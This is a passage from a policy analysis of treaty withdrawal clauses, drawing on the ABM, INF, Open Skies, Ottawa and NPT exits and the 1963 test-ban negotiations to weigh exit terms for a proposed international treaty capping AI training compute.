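Another likely reason is that negotiators doubted states would respect a longer period. A government that believed its survival was at stake would probably not keep limiting its forces for another year to comply with a treaty. A shorter period gives the other parties less warning, but the departing state may be more willing to comply until the period ends.

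The Paris Agreement places a lighter burden on a reluctant government that must remain a member for another year before leaving, because each party sets its own emissions target. Many have been slow even to report one. Finke notes that by September 2025 only 57 of 194 parties had submitted the plans due that February. Long notice may also reassure the other members of environmental treaties, which, as Peacock and colleagues note, have struggled to attract and keep enough members.

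How long the forbidden weapon takes to build also matters. A battleship took several years, so the rivals of a power leaving the naval treaty would have had the two years' notice and then much of the construction time to respond. The rivals of a leading AI power could not count on that extra time.

### Which treaties prevent an early exit?

Like the Kyoto Protocol, the Paris Agreement makes a party wait three years before it may give a year's notice of withdrawal. Huikuri (2023) illustrates the effect with the first US withdrawal. Donald Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave. Because the agreement had taken effect on 4 November 2016, his government could not give formal notice until 4 November 2019, and the United States remained a party until 4 November 2020. The three years run separately for each party, so a state that leaves and rejoins has to wait again.

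The Outer Space Treaty barred notice of withdrawal during the first year after it took effect and requires a year's notice, so no original party could leave for two years. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer has the same structure with a four-year bar, which makes the minimum membership five years.

None of the treaties with a supreme interests clause bars withdrawal for an initial period. Any party to the NPT could have given three months' notice the day after the treaty took effect. The treaty's initial 25-year term determined how long it would last for the states that stayed, as did the ten- and fifteen-year terms of the two START treaties. A bar would be hard to combine with a supreme interests clause, because a state would have to promise that no threat to its supreme interests would arise for several years, or that it would do nothing about one that did.

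The naval treaty is the only weapons treaty in the table that bound the leading military powers for a long time. No party could end it before 31 December 1936. But under Article XXII, a party at war could suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended, if it judged that the war affected the naval defence of its national security. If any party gave notice, the treaty ended for everyone when the notice period ran out, so no navy had to stay within the limits while a former party built freely.

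A treaty can instead bind a state for a period after it leaves. Huikuri contrasts the International Monetary Fund, which members may leave at any time, with the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments made before a state withdraws for 20 years after the withdrawal. Drafters who consider a long notice period unrealistic could use such duties to make leaving less attractive.

### What else do the clauses require?

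Three of the weapons treaties require the parties to meet after one of them gives notice. The naval treaty gave them a year to do so, which left at least another year before the limits ended. The CFE treaty requires a conference to open within 21 days of the notice, and Open Skies requires one 30 to 60 days after it. Under the other treaties, the departing state notifies the other parties, which are not obliged to do anything. A fixed meeting date would be more useful in an AI treaty with three or four months' notice than in the naval treaty, because spending several weeks deciding whether to meet would take up too much of the notice period.

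The CFE treaty also lets a party withdraw if another party acquires so many tanks, aircraft or other arms outside the treaty's limits that they obviously threaten the balance of forces in Europe. An AI treaty could cover Finke's main worry with a similarly specific clause that lets parties leave if a non-party obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap. The other parties could check this more easily than a general claim about supreme interests, provided they could count the non-party's chips.

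Under the Ottawa Convention and the nuclear prohibition treaty, a withdrawing state that is involved in an armed conflict when its notice period ends stays bound until the conflict is over. The naval treaty instead let a party at war suspend its limits. In an AI treaty, the stricter rule would make it unlawful to resume training just when a government most wanted a military advantage, but the other parties would still need some means of stopping it.

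Small differences in wording can also change how long a state must wait. New START counted three months from the day the other party received the notice. The Council of Europe's AI convention also counts three months from receipt, but withdrawal takes effect only on the first day of the following month. Notices received on 2 January and 31 January would both take effect on 1 May, a wait of almost four months for the earlier one.

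The Council of Europe's AI convention has one of the easiest exits in the table. Under Article 35, a party may leave at any time by giving the Secretary General three months' notice, without stating a reason or informing the UN Security Council. The article may reflect the Council of Europe's usual practice more than any judgement about AI, since Helfer notes that the organisation published model final clauses for its conventions as early as 1980. An easy exit is also reasonable for a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A government that stopped protecting its citizens from harmful uses of AI would gain no military lead over the remaining parties, so they would not need much time to prepare. A state leaving a compute cap could gain such a lead, and three months' notice without stated grounds would give the others little protection.

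## What have states done between giving notice and leaving?

Since 2001, the United States has left the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and Open Skies, and five European states have left the Ottawa landmine convention. All four treaties' exit clauses require six months' notice, so the remaining parties had half a year to respond, and the departing states could use the same period to prepare.

| Departing state and treaty | Notice | Exit | First formerly banned act | Days after exit |
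|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ABM | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | Groundbreaking for interceptor silos, 15 June 2002 (legal status disputed) | 2 |
| | | | Missile defence test with a ship's radar, 14 October 2002 | 123 |
| United States, INF | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | Flight test of a ground-launched cruise missile, 18 August 2019 | 16 |
| United States, Open Skies | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 | None, since the treaty bans no weapon | – |
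| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, Ottawa | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Not established | – |
| Finland, Ottawa | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Not established | – |
| Poland, Ottawa | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Not established | – |

### The ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles, on the theory that if one side built such a defence, the other would build more missiles to overcome it. By 2001 President George W. Bush's administration wanted such a defence and tried to persuade Russia to abandon the treaty jointly. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said this took "the better part of the year", according to Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*, a report for the Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group. Vladimir Putin was willing to amend the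 treaty but not to leave it. So the two governments did most of their bargaining over the treaty before the notice period began.

The United States gave notice of its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the diplomatic note, in which the United States said that a number of states and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that some were prepared to use them against it. It also said that several states were developing long-range missiles.

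The timing also suited a construction schedule. The Pentagon planned to build five silos for interceptor missiles at Fort Greely, an army site in central Alaska, in the spring or summer of 2002. Months before the notice, Gronlund and Wright calculated in *The Alaska Test Bed Fallacy* that if the silos broke the treaty, the government would have to give notice in the autumn or winter of 2001. It gave notice in December, and work on the silos began in June. The six-month wait seems to have determined when the government announced its departure, without delaying construction.

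Preliminary work at the site had started in August 2001, before the notice. On 16 April 2002, two months before the exit, Boeing awarded the Bechtel Corporation a contract worth about $60 million to build the silos, starting in mid-June. The Army awarded a second contract the same day, potentially worth more than $250 million, for the surrounding base, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Test Site Contracts Awarded*. In May, the head of the Missile Defense Agency, Ronald Kadish, said silo work would start on 14 June, the first day the treaty no longer applied (the Lawrence Journal-World's *Date set for work on missile defense*). He attended the groundbreaking on 15 June, two days after the exit.

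It is debatable whether the ABM Treaty had banned breaking ground at Fort Greely. The treaty allowed each side to add a test site by declaring it within 30 days of starting construction, as long as its test sites held no more than 15 silos in total. Boese noted in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (2002) that Fort Greely would have been legal if the Pentagon had built it strictly for testing, its official purpose. But a Missile Defense Agency spokesman told VOA that construction had to await the withdrawal because the programme's ultimate goal was to protect all 50 states. Gronlund and Wright had a stronger reason to doubt the official purpose. Safety rules prevented the Pentagon from launching interceptors from this inland site, so the silos would have been little use for flight tests, but they could have held missiles for an emergency.

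The first clear case came on 14 October 2002, 123 days after the exit, when a destroyer's radar tracked the target in a test against a mock long-range warhead. The treaty had banned this use of sea-based systems. The interceptor did not use the radar's data. According to *Ground-Based Midcourse Defense Hits Again* (Boese, 2002), the test was almost two months late because engineers had to replace rocket motors. Technical trouble therefore explains part of the 123-day gap, and the United States could have acted sooner.

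Russia used the notice period for the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty to negotiate a different treaty. In November 2001 Bush had promised to cut deployed long-range nuclear warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, but he was reluctant to make the promise legally binding. Russia insisted on a binding agreement, and the United States accepted this in February 2002. The two presidents signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty on 24 May, three weeks before the withdrawal took effect. Bleek (2002), in *U.S., Russia Sign Treaty Cutting Deployed Nuclear Forces*, reports that either country could leave the new treaty on three months' notice, without claiming that its supreme interests were at risk. American negotiators had also wanted the right to exceed the treaty's limits on 45 days' notice, but did not get it.

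Russia's retaliation was mostly symbolic. The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never taken effect. Ahlström concludes that the withdrawal had no negative consequences for the United States. Russia had little reason to respond quickly. Putin said that Russian missiles could already overcome missile defences, and his defence minister called the American system "virtual". The Pentagon did not expect to have even an emergency capability at Fort Greely until September 2004, more than two years after the exit.

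### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned its parties from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the US State Department reported every year from 2014 that Russia was breaking the treaty, which Russia denied.

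The United States cited this violation as its reason for leaving when it gave notice on 2 February 2019. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Watch, March 20, 2019* (2019), it would leave on 2 August unless Russia returned to compliance. The United States also suspended its own obligations at once, and Russia announced a suspension in response.

The American suspension allowed preparations that would otherwise have been banned during the notice period. VOA reported a Pentagon spokeswoman as saying that the military would begin making components for test missiles, which would have been inconsistent with the treaty until 2 February. She said the work could be reversed if Russia complied before August. If the work went ahead as announced, the United States began formerly banned activity before it left the treaty, and the sixteen days in the table measure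 only the time from its exit to the first visible test.

On 13 March, Pentagon officials announced that they would test two missiles after the INF Treaty ended (Taheran 2019, *U.S. to Test INF Treaty-Range Missiles*). One was a ground-launched version of the Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile, with a range of about 1,000 kilometres, which they hoped to fly in August. The other was an intermediate-range ballistic missile, planned for November. The Pentagon also asked Congress for nearly $100 million to develop three missile systems that would exceed the treaty's limits (Reif and Bugos, *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*).

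On 18 August the Tomahawk variant flew more than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher on San Nicolas Island, off California, and hit its target (DSIAC's *DoD Conducts Ground Launch Cruise Missile Test* (2019)). Russia had spent the six-month notice period denying the violation and had not returned to compliance. The period gave it another chance to comply but no new reason to do so. If the American account was right, Russia was already producing and deploying a banned missile, so it did not need the notice period to catch up.

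### Open Skies

The Open Skies treaty lets its parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The United States gave notice on 22 May 2020. It did not have to give a reason, but it complained that Russia was restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. As it had with the INF Treaty, it said it might reconsider if Russia complied.

On 6 July, 45 days after the notice, the remaining parties held the conference that the treaty requires. The United States still left on 22 November. The treaty bans no weapon, so the United States had no forbidden capability to prepare and just stopped taking part in the flights.

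The other parties' main problem was how to continue without the United States. Russia wanted assurances that America's allies would not give the United States images taken over Russian territory. When it did not get those assurances, Russia announced in January 2021 that it would leave too, and it left that December. An AI treaty could face a similar problem if inspectors collected sensitive information about data centres. After one power left, its rival might refuse further inspections by that power's allies.

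### The Ottawa Convention

The Ottawa Convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. According to Pihlak's master's thesis on withdrawal from arms control treaties, *Relvastuskontrollilepingutest lahkumine rahvusvahelises õiguses* (2026), five states bordering Russia decided in 2025 to leave the convention, arguing that the security situation had changed and they needed the means to defend themselves.

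They made their intentions public well before giving formal notice. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving on 18 March 2025, and Finland's government announced its plan to do the same two weeks later. Other parties had about nine months' warning of the Baltic states' exit, compared with the six months the treaty required.

During the notice period, the departing states could plan mine production but could not start it. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply with the convention, so it could not rely on its old stockpile. By the summer of 2025, Finland and Lithuania were planning to start production in 2026. A factory can start making mines without an announcement, so the first act that the convention had banned is harder to date than a missile test.

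The remaining parties had little to do during the notice period. The five states wanted mines to use against Russia, which had never joined the convention, so their departure did not threaten the members that stayed. Those members also could not remove the reason for leaving. An AI treaty would face a similar situation if a party left because a state outside it was catching up. The remaining parties might sympathise, but they would also have to worry about what the departing state built.

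The convention's ban on leaving during an armed conflict probably encouraged the five states to leave early. A government that feared an invasion had reason to give notice while still at peace, even if it did not yet need mines. Ukraine, already at war, could not lawfully do the same. A similar rule in an AI treaty might lead governments to withdraw as a precaution when relations with a rival worsened.

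### Did any state change its mind?

None of these notices led to a reversal. The INF and Open Skies notices left room for one, but only if Russia accepted a charge it denied. During the ABM notice period, 31 members of the US House of Representatives sued to stop the withdrawal, arguing that the president could not leave a treaty on his own. They filed only two days before the exit, and the suit did not prevent it.

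States have reversed withdrawals from other treaties. South Africa revoked its notice to leave the International Criminal Court, and North Korea halted its first withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, though it left ten years later. But in the four treaties here, the departing governments had usually made up their minds before they gave notice.

The period before notice may be the better time to bargain. In October 2001 Rumsfeld announced that the Pentagon would not use certain radars in upcoming tests because others might see this as a violation of the ABM Treaty. Boese, in *Pentagon Puts Off Missile Defense Testing, Citing ABM Treaty*, thought the announcement was both a goodwill gesture to Russia and a warning that time was running out. The gesture gave up little, since the Pentagon had already postponed the main test for technical reasons. But the United States was still offering restraint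 in exchange for a deal, and it had much less reason to do so after giving notice in December.

The four cases cannot show how often an exit clause leads to a compromise or deters a departure. They leave out threats of withdrawal that ended in agreement, as well as governments that considered leaving but decided that six months was too long to wait. If Putin and Bush had agreed in autumn 2001 to amend the ABM Treaty, for example, the United States would have given no notice, and a list of withdrawals would not include the episode, even though the threat of withdrawal had produced the agreement. The United States was also the state that left in three of the four cases, and a weaker state might use the notice period differently. Finally, public records might not reveal secret violations during that period.

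### How much was ready before the exit?

In both the ABM and INF cases, the first clearly banned test used naval equipment that the treaty had allowed for another purpose. The destroyer's radar belonged to a system the Navy was developing against shorter-range missiles, which the ABM Treaty did not cover. The Tomahawk was legal when launched from a ship, because the INF Treaty applied only to ground-launched missiles. The United States therefore only had to adapt a working system, which took far less time than designing one.

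Research that the treaties permitted also helped. By the time the United States left the ABM Treaty, the Pentagon had carried out six interception tests under it, four of them successful. The U.S. Department of Defense said it had begun research on ground-launched missiles in 2017, within the INF Treaty's limits and about two years before the exit. The effect of this research is hard to separate from that of the components the Pentagon planned to make during the suspension. Already having the Tomahawk probably saved more time than either.

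These preparations brought the first test closer but did not immediately produce a usable weapon. The new booster rocket for the Alaskan interceptors was well behind schedule, for reasons unrelated to the treaty. The Pentagon had planned to fly it three times in the first half of 2000, but the first flight took place only in August 2001, and the second failed that December. Even after the ABM exit, engineers did not expect to use the new booster in an interception test until late 2003.

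Russia therefore had much more than six months before it might face a working American defence. In an AI treaty, the radar and the Tomahawk would correspond to chips that a state lawfully used to run existing models and engineers who had trained systems below the cap. But a departing state would have nothing like silos or a new rocket to build first.

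## Does pleading "supreme interests" restrain a state that wants to leave?

When the United States left the ABM and INF treaties, it had to claim that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. Neither treaty gave Russia a way to overrule that claim. Whether a supreme interests clause restrains a state depends on what the clause requires and who judges whether the state has met the requirement. American, British and Soviet negotiators disagreed about both when they drafted the original clause for the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in July 1963.

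### How the clause came about

In August 1962, the United States and Britain proposed a test ban with specific grounds for withdrawal. A party could leave, for example, if another party had broken the treaty, or if a state outside it had carried out nuclear explosions that might endanger the party's national security. The Americans were thinking mainly of China, which they expected to stay outside the treaty and test a bomb. A party wanting to leave could also request a conference to assess the situation, according to *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005).

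On 17 July 1963 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked for no withdrawal clause, arguing that mentioning withdrawal would make the treaty less impressive to the public. The chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, reported the British reply in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*. Lord Hailsham sympathised with Gromyko but thought it better to write down the circumstances that would allow withdrawal, because the Soviet Union had already said it would reconsider its position if France kept testing, and the United States had a similar worry about China. He added that a party might leave suddenly if the treaty didn't require notice. Harriman warned that without a withdrawal clause, the US Senate might attach its own reservations, including some that Moscow would dislike.

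The next day the Soviet side offered a clause based on "extraordinary circumstances". Harriman objected that this could mean almost anything. On 19 July he proposed referring instead to any nuclear explosion in the places where the treaty banned them, with a time limit so that a party could not cite an old explosion to justify leaving. In exchange, he offered to drop an American provision for peaceful nuclear explosions, which Gromyko disliked. Gromyko still refused to mention explosions because doing so would single out a possible violator. He preferred broader language and said everyone would understand that it referred to explosions, though any state could use its sovereign right to leave anyway. Harriman hinted that the talks might fail over this, according to the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*.

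Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* that the Soviet wording would produce a "totally illusory" arrangement, because a party could cancel the treaty on 90 days' notice for any reason. He held that any state has the power to leave a treaty if its supreme interests are in danger, but has the right to leave only if another party violates the treaty, international law recognises an exception or the treaty itself provides for withdrawal.

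The compromise kept Gromyko's broad language but required the events to be "related to the subject matter of this treaty". Bunn and Timerbaev explain that he wanted to avoid any hint to China that the drafters had its future actions in mind. The compromise dropped the conference and the time limit. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) shows that at a meeting in Washington on 21 July, the CIA's director, John McCone, accepted a clause tied to the treaty's content and favoured 60 to 90 days' notice over a longer period. The negotiators settled on three months' notice.

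### What the words require

The clause, as Hansard printed it that July, sets several conditions. "Extraordinary events" means that something must have happened, so a new government's change of mind would not be enough. But the event need not be a surprise, since the Americans wanted the clause mainly for Chinese tests, which they expected. This makes the clause wider than the Vienna Convention's rule on fundamental changes of circumstances, which excludes changes the parties foresaw.

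The events must also be "related to the subject matter" of the treaty. For the 1963 treaty, Bunn and Timerbaev take the subject matter to be above-ground nuclear testing. In an AI treaty, how many events met this condition would depend on how the drafters described the treaty's purpose. A rival's discovery of a much more efficient training method might fall outside the subject of a treaty that only capped the size of training runs, but it would clearly fall within the subject of one that aimed to prevent superintelligence.

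"Have jeopardized" is in the past tense, but jeopardizing something only means putting it at risk. A state therefore need not wait until a rival has finished a forbidden system, though a forecast that the rival might start building one next year would be a weak ground for leaving. The clause does not define "supreme interests", and "if it decides" lets the departing state judge whether those interests have been jeopardized.

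### Who can reject a state's reasons?

On one reading, those last words let a state decide for itself whether to leave. Rusk told the Senate in August 1963 that the United States need "answer to no tribunal" when making that decision. The American delegation to a 2005 conference on the NPT similarly called withdrawal a "sovereign right".

The legal scholar Schwelb (1964), in *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law*, agreed with Rusk that no outside body had authority over the decision. But he argued that the parties could not have intended an "unfettered right" to escape their obligations, so a state must make its decision in good faith. Cohn (1989), in *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, builds on this argument and holds that general principles of international law limit how states may use the clause. Bunn and Timerbaev go further. Because the NPT requires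 a withdrawing state to state the events behind its decision, they conclude that the other parties and the Security Council may judge whether its reasons are adequate.

Both readings leave the initial decision to the state, but they differ on whether that decision can be wrong. If it can, a government that invents an event, or cites one unconnected with the treaty, has not met the conditions for leaving and still has to comply. Rusk's statements are compatible with this view, because a treaty can set a standard without creating a tribunal to apply it.

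The history of the clause favours the stricter reading. If a state could leave for any reason, the words about events and subject matter would have no effect, and Harriman would have had little reason to give up another provision to get tighter wording. Negotiators also knew how to write a withdrawal clause that required no grounds, as they did four years later in the Outer Space Treaty.

The NPT negotiations are weaker evidence. Bunn and Timerbaev quote Egypt's view that withdrawal should not be a matter of "absolute discretionary power" and should depend on a violation or on another state supplying nuclear weapons. But according to their notes, Egypt said this in March 1966, before the American and Soviet delegations had presented the final wording, so it shows what Egypt wanted in a withdrawal clause, not how it interpreted the final one. Brazil later proposed additional grounds and got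 little support, which at least suggests that other delegations thought the listed grounds mattered.

The United States has used the stricter reading against another party. Before START I was signed in 1991, the Soviet Union declared that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty could justify leaving START. The United States replied that only events that had jeopardized a party's supreme interests could justify withdrawal, and that the Soviet claim was "without legal or military foundation", according to a statement quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Fourteen years later, the United States was defending a sovereign right to leave the NPT. A government may well prefer a stricter standard for its rivals than for itself.

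The stricter reading is hard to enforce. The 1963 treaty has no procedure for settling disputes. Schwelb noted that many parties had accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, but thought this would help only with disputes about other articles. The Security Council can act against a threat to peace if its permanent members agree. The remaining parties could declare a withdrawal invalid and impose sanctions, but they could also stop trading with a state that had left lawfully.

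Ahlström was not persuaded by any of the reasons that the United States gave for leaving the ABM Treaty or that North Korea gave for leaving the NPT. He warns that the lack of consequences for either state may make supreme-interests clauses easier to use in future. Under an AI treaty, a court would probably also need longer than the notice period to rule on a state's reasons. Those reasons would matter more if something practical depended on them. For instance, countries that export chips could agree beforehand to stop supplying a departing state unless its stated reasons were adequate.

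### Other grounds for exit

Drafters could let states leave without giving a reason. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (Taheran 2023) explains that NATO's founding treaty lets any member leave on a year's notice once the treaty has been in force for twenty years. Such a clause avoids the accusation that worried Gromyko, because a government leaving an AI treaty during a crisis would not have to announce that a rival had endangered its survival. But the other members would then know less about what might persuade it to stay, and only waiting periods and notice would slow its exit.

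A closed list of triggers, like the one in the 1962 draft, limits the facts a state may cite, but it may still leave the judgement to the state. Under that draft, each party would have assessed the danger to its own security. A listed event also doesn't force a state to leave. The United States stayed in the treaty after China tested a nuclear bomb above ground in 1964.

A list of events that justify withdrawal suits a test ban better than an AI treaty. A nuclear explosion is a distinct event, but a rival could gain a dangerous AI capability through better algorithms, without any training run above the cap. If the list mentioned only large training runs, a government facing that rival could not lawfully withdraw. Harriman's time limit would still be worth copying, because it would stop a state from citing an old incident as an excuse to leave.

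Drafters could instead ask a technical panel to confirm the facts. The nearest precedent is President Clinton's 1995 statement on leaving the CTBT. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX*, the statement named the experts who would advise the secretaries of defense and energy on certifying nuclear weapons, including the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command. All were American officials, and the treaty required none of this. But the arrangement separated the technical question of whether a weapon was still reliable from the political decision to leave.

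An AI panel could similarly determine whether a non-party had enough chips for a training run at the cap, without deciding whether this endangered anyone's supreme interests. It would have to estimate the number of chips from sales, satellite images and electricity use, since a non-party would have no duty to admit inspectors. It would also need a deadline and a rule for tied votes, because in a treaty between the United States and China, for example, a panel with equal numbers from each side could easily deadlock.

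### Could a legislature act as a brake?

The remaining option is to require approval from the departing state's legislature. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but does not mention leaving one. Bradley and Helfer report in *Treaty Exit in the United States* that nineteenth-century presidents usually obtained some form of legislative approval before withdrawing, while presidents since the early twentieth century have regularly acted alone.

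The best-known challenge came after Jimmy Carter decided in 1978 to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, using its one-year notice clause. Members of Congress sued in *Goldwater v. Carter* and won in the first court, but an appeals court reversed the decision. It reasoned that a president needs the Senate's consent to appoint senior officials but can generally dismiss them without it, so leaving a treaty need not follow the same procedure as joining one. It also stressed that the president represents the country abroad and that the Senate had approved a treaty containing a withdrawal clause. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without settling the question. Four of the nine justices considered it a political matter, and a fifth thought it was not ready for a decision. A lower court later also dismissed the lawsuit over the ABM Treaty.

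Under the appeals court's reasoning, an ordinary exit clause in an AI treaty could strengthen a president's claim to act alone. Senators who wanted a say in withdrawal would do better to make that a condition of their consent to the treaty. Congress can also try to impose limits later, but a president may not accept them. In December 2019, Congress prohibited the use of federal funds to leave NATO. Donald Trump signed the law, but he came close to claiming exclusive presidential authority in his statement on that provision and on others about the Open Skies Treaty. The United States left Open Skies eleven months later.

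Taheran argues that a president who defies Congress in this way acts with the weakest constitutional authority, and that the Supreme Court should decide such a case. She also cites a proposal by the legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr that Congress could allow withdrawal only for cause. If Congress did this for an AI treaty, an American court might have to consider whether the claimed extraordinary events had occurred, which no international court is likely to do. But American judges have so far avoided much easier questions about treaty exit.

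Where courts require legislative approval, the requirement may only delay a withdrawal. The UK Supreme Court ruled that the government needed Parliament's approval to leave the European Union. Parliament gave it, and the government started the withdrawal process in March 2017, nine months after the referendum. Bradley and Helfer doubt that this ruling offers much guidance for the United States, but they see a stronger case for legislative approval when a treaty affects rights at home. An AI treaty would restrict what private companies may train and research, so the case for involving Congress would be stronger than for most arms control treaties.

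They also note that a government can respond faster than a legislature to changing events, which matters if an outsider is building a forbidden system. Drafters could reduce the delay by letting a state give notice first and obtain legislative approval before the notice period ends. But requiring approval would hardly slow China, where the Communist Party controls the legislature. The University of Michigan Law School's *Treaty Exit* explains that international law does not address how a state decides to leave, so the treaty itself would have to make proof of approval a condition of valid notice.

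### Three claims a departing state might make

The table applies these options to three reasons a government might give for leaving an AI treaty.

| Exit terms | A non-party is nearing the compute cap | Another party may have conducted a secret training run | The limits have supposedly caused an economic slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme interests, state as sole judge | Passes | Passes | Passes |
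| Supreme interests, stricter reading | Probably passes if the cap is close to the frontier | Passes with credible evidence | Probably fails |
| No reasons required | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Closed list based on the 1962 draft | Fails until the non-party exceeds the cap | Passes if the state may judge the violation itself | Fails |
| Technical panel | Passes if the panel can confirm the chips | Uncertain | Fails |
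| Legislative approval | Depends on the vote | Depends on the vote | Depends on the vote |

The seriousness of the first claim depends on how high the cap is. A non-party approaching the low cap that MIRI proposes would only be repeating old work, so a party could hardly call the event extraordinary. If the cap were close to the current frontier, a non-party approaching it might be about to take the lead. The trigger in the 1962 draft would then come too late, because it required an explosion to have taken place. The United States could have answered a first Chinese test with tests of its own, but a single large training run might produce the system the treaty was meant to prevent. A list for AI would therefore work better with a trigger like the CFE treaty's, but based on the non-party's stock of chips.

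A suspected secret training run would be hard to prove. A government might have good evidence from spies or intercepted messages but be unable to reveal it, so the other parties could not tell whether its alarm was sincere or a pretext. A panel might well find nothing conclusive, particularly if the suspected party refused to let it inspect a site. The treaty could treat that refusal as sufficient grounds for leaving, since a refusal is much easier to prove than the run.

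The two readings of the supreme interests clause differ most on the economic claim. If the state is the sole judge, it can say that the limits caused the slump, which makes the slump related to the treaty. On the stricter reading, the parties accepted lost growth when they agreed to the limits. Recessions are also common, and Bunn and Timerbaev reject North Korea's complaint about military exercises partly because such exercises had happened many times before. An exceptionally deep slump might qualify as extraordinary, but the government would still have to show that the treaty had caused it.

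A legislature might nevertheless find the economic claim the easiest to accept. Its members would hear about lost jobs from voters, while the evidence of a secret training run might be classified and technical. Requiring legislative approval for withdrawal could therefore let a state leave over a recession but keep it in the treaty when a rival was close to building a forbidden system.

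## What does notifying the Security Council achieve?

Five of the weapons treaties compared earlier, including the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, require a departing state to notify the UN Security Council. The NPT was the first to do so. Its drafters took the supreme interests clause from the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which required notice only to the other parties.

In February 1968, Brazil questioned the added requirement to notify the Security Council. It argued that the UN Charter made the Council responsible for peace and security but gave it no part in treaty withdrawal procedures. Bunn and Timerbaev quote the replies. The American delegate said the Council should discuss a situation that could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate said the departing state should give the Council its reasons directly, because this would help the Council do its job. The negotiators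 kept the wording.

### What the Council may do

The NPT's exit clause binds only the departing state, which must send its notice and reasons three months in advance. The Council doesn't have to meet, discuss the reasons or reply. To act, it must use its powers under the UN Charter, which let it impose sanctions or authorise force once it finds a threat to peace. Using them requires nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. Bunn and Timerbaev believe the Council could use these powers to delay, prevent or set conditions for a withdrawal.

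Notifying the Security Council gives it information and a date by which to respond. The three months' notice gives its members time to consult and negotiate a resolution. Notice does not add to the Council's powers, since it may take up a threat to peace whenever its members choose.

### North Korea's first notice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) until 1992. The inspectors found evidence that it had probably separated more plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, than it had reported. North Korea refused their request to see other sites nearby. After the IAEA's board backed the inspectors, North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it was leaving the treaty. It did not offer to admit inspectors during the notice period, although the treaty still bound it.

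North Korea gave two reasons for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty: a joint US-South Korean military exercise called Team Spirit and a lack of impartiality among the inspectors. Bunn and Timerbaev reject both. They note that the exercise did not involve nuclear weapons and that the United States had removed its own from South Korea in 1991. They also argue that biased inspections would have nothing to do with the treaty's subject matter. This is less convincing, because the treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. A better objection is that North Korea was complaining about an inspection request that might have exposed a violation. A state leaving an AI treaty could easily make the same complaint about the people inspecting its data centres.

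The Security Council responded on 11 May with Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and comply with its inspection agreement. Thirteen members voted in favour, while China and Pakistan abstained. The resolution imposed no sanctions. According to Bunn and Timerbaev, China would not agree to compel North Korea to stay and apparently wanted the United States to negotiate with it instead.

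The United States did negotiate, and on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea suspended its notice. It had refused the Council's call to admit the inspectors, so the talks probably did more than the resolution to keep it in the treaty. Bunn and Timerbaev also credit former President Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang, but that came a year later, in June 1994, while the Clinton administration was considering military force. The visit led to the Agreed Framework of October 1994, which restrained North Korea's plutonium production but apparently not its secret work on uranium.

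### The second notice

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. It argued that all but one day of the three-month notice period had already passed in 1993. Ahlström describes the announcement as revoking a ten-year "moratorium" on the earlier withdrawal.

North Korea now also complained that President George W. Bush had included it in an "axis of evil", and claimed that the United States was planning a pre-emptive strike. Bunn and Timerbaev point out that the 1993 notice contained neither reason. North Korea could count the time that had passed in 1993 only if it relied on the reasons it gave then, so to cite new events it had to give a new notice and wait three months.

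The Council did not act on North Korea's 2003 notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China and Russia insisted on negotiations, and China would probably have vetoed an order to North Korea. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. The sanctions resolution, Resolution 1718, was adopted five days after the test and also demanded that North Korea retract its "announcement of withdrawal" and return to the treaty. This wording let the Council avoid deciding whether North Korea had legally left.

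*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full MIRI draft. It cites Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea, as a precedent for acting against a state that has already left a treaty, but acknowledges that the sanctions did not stop the country's weapons programme.

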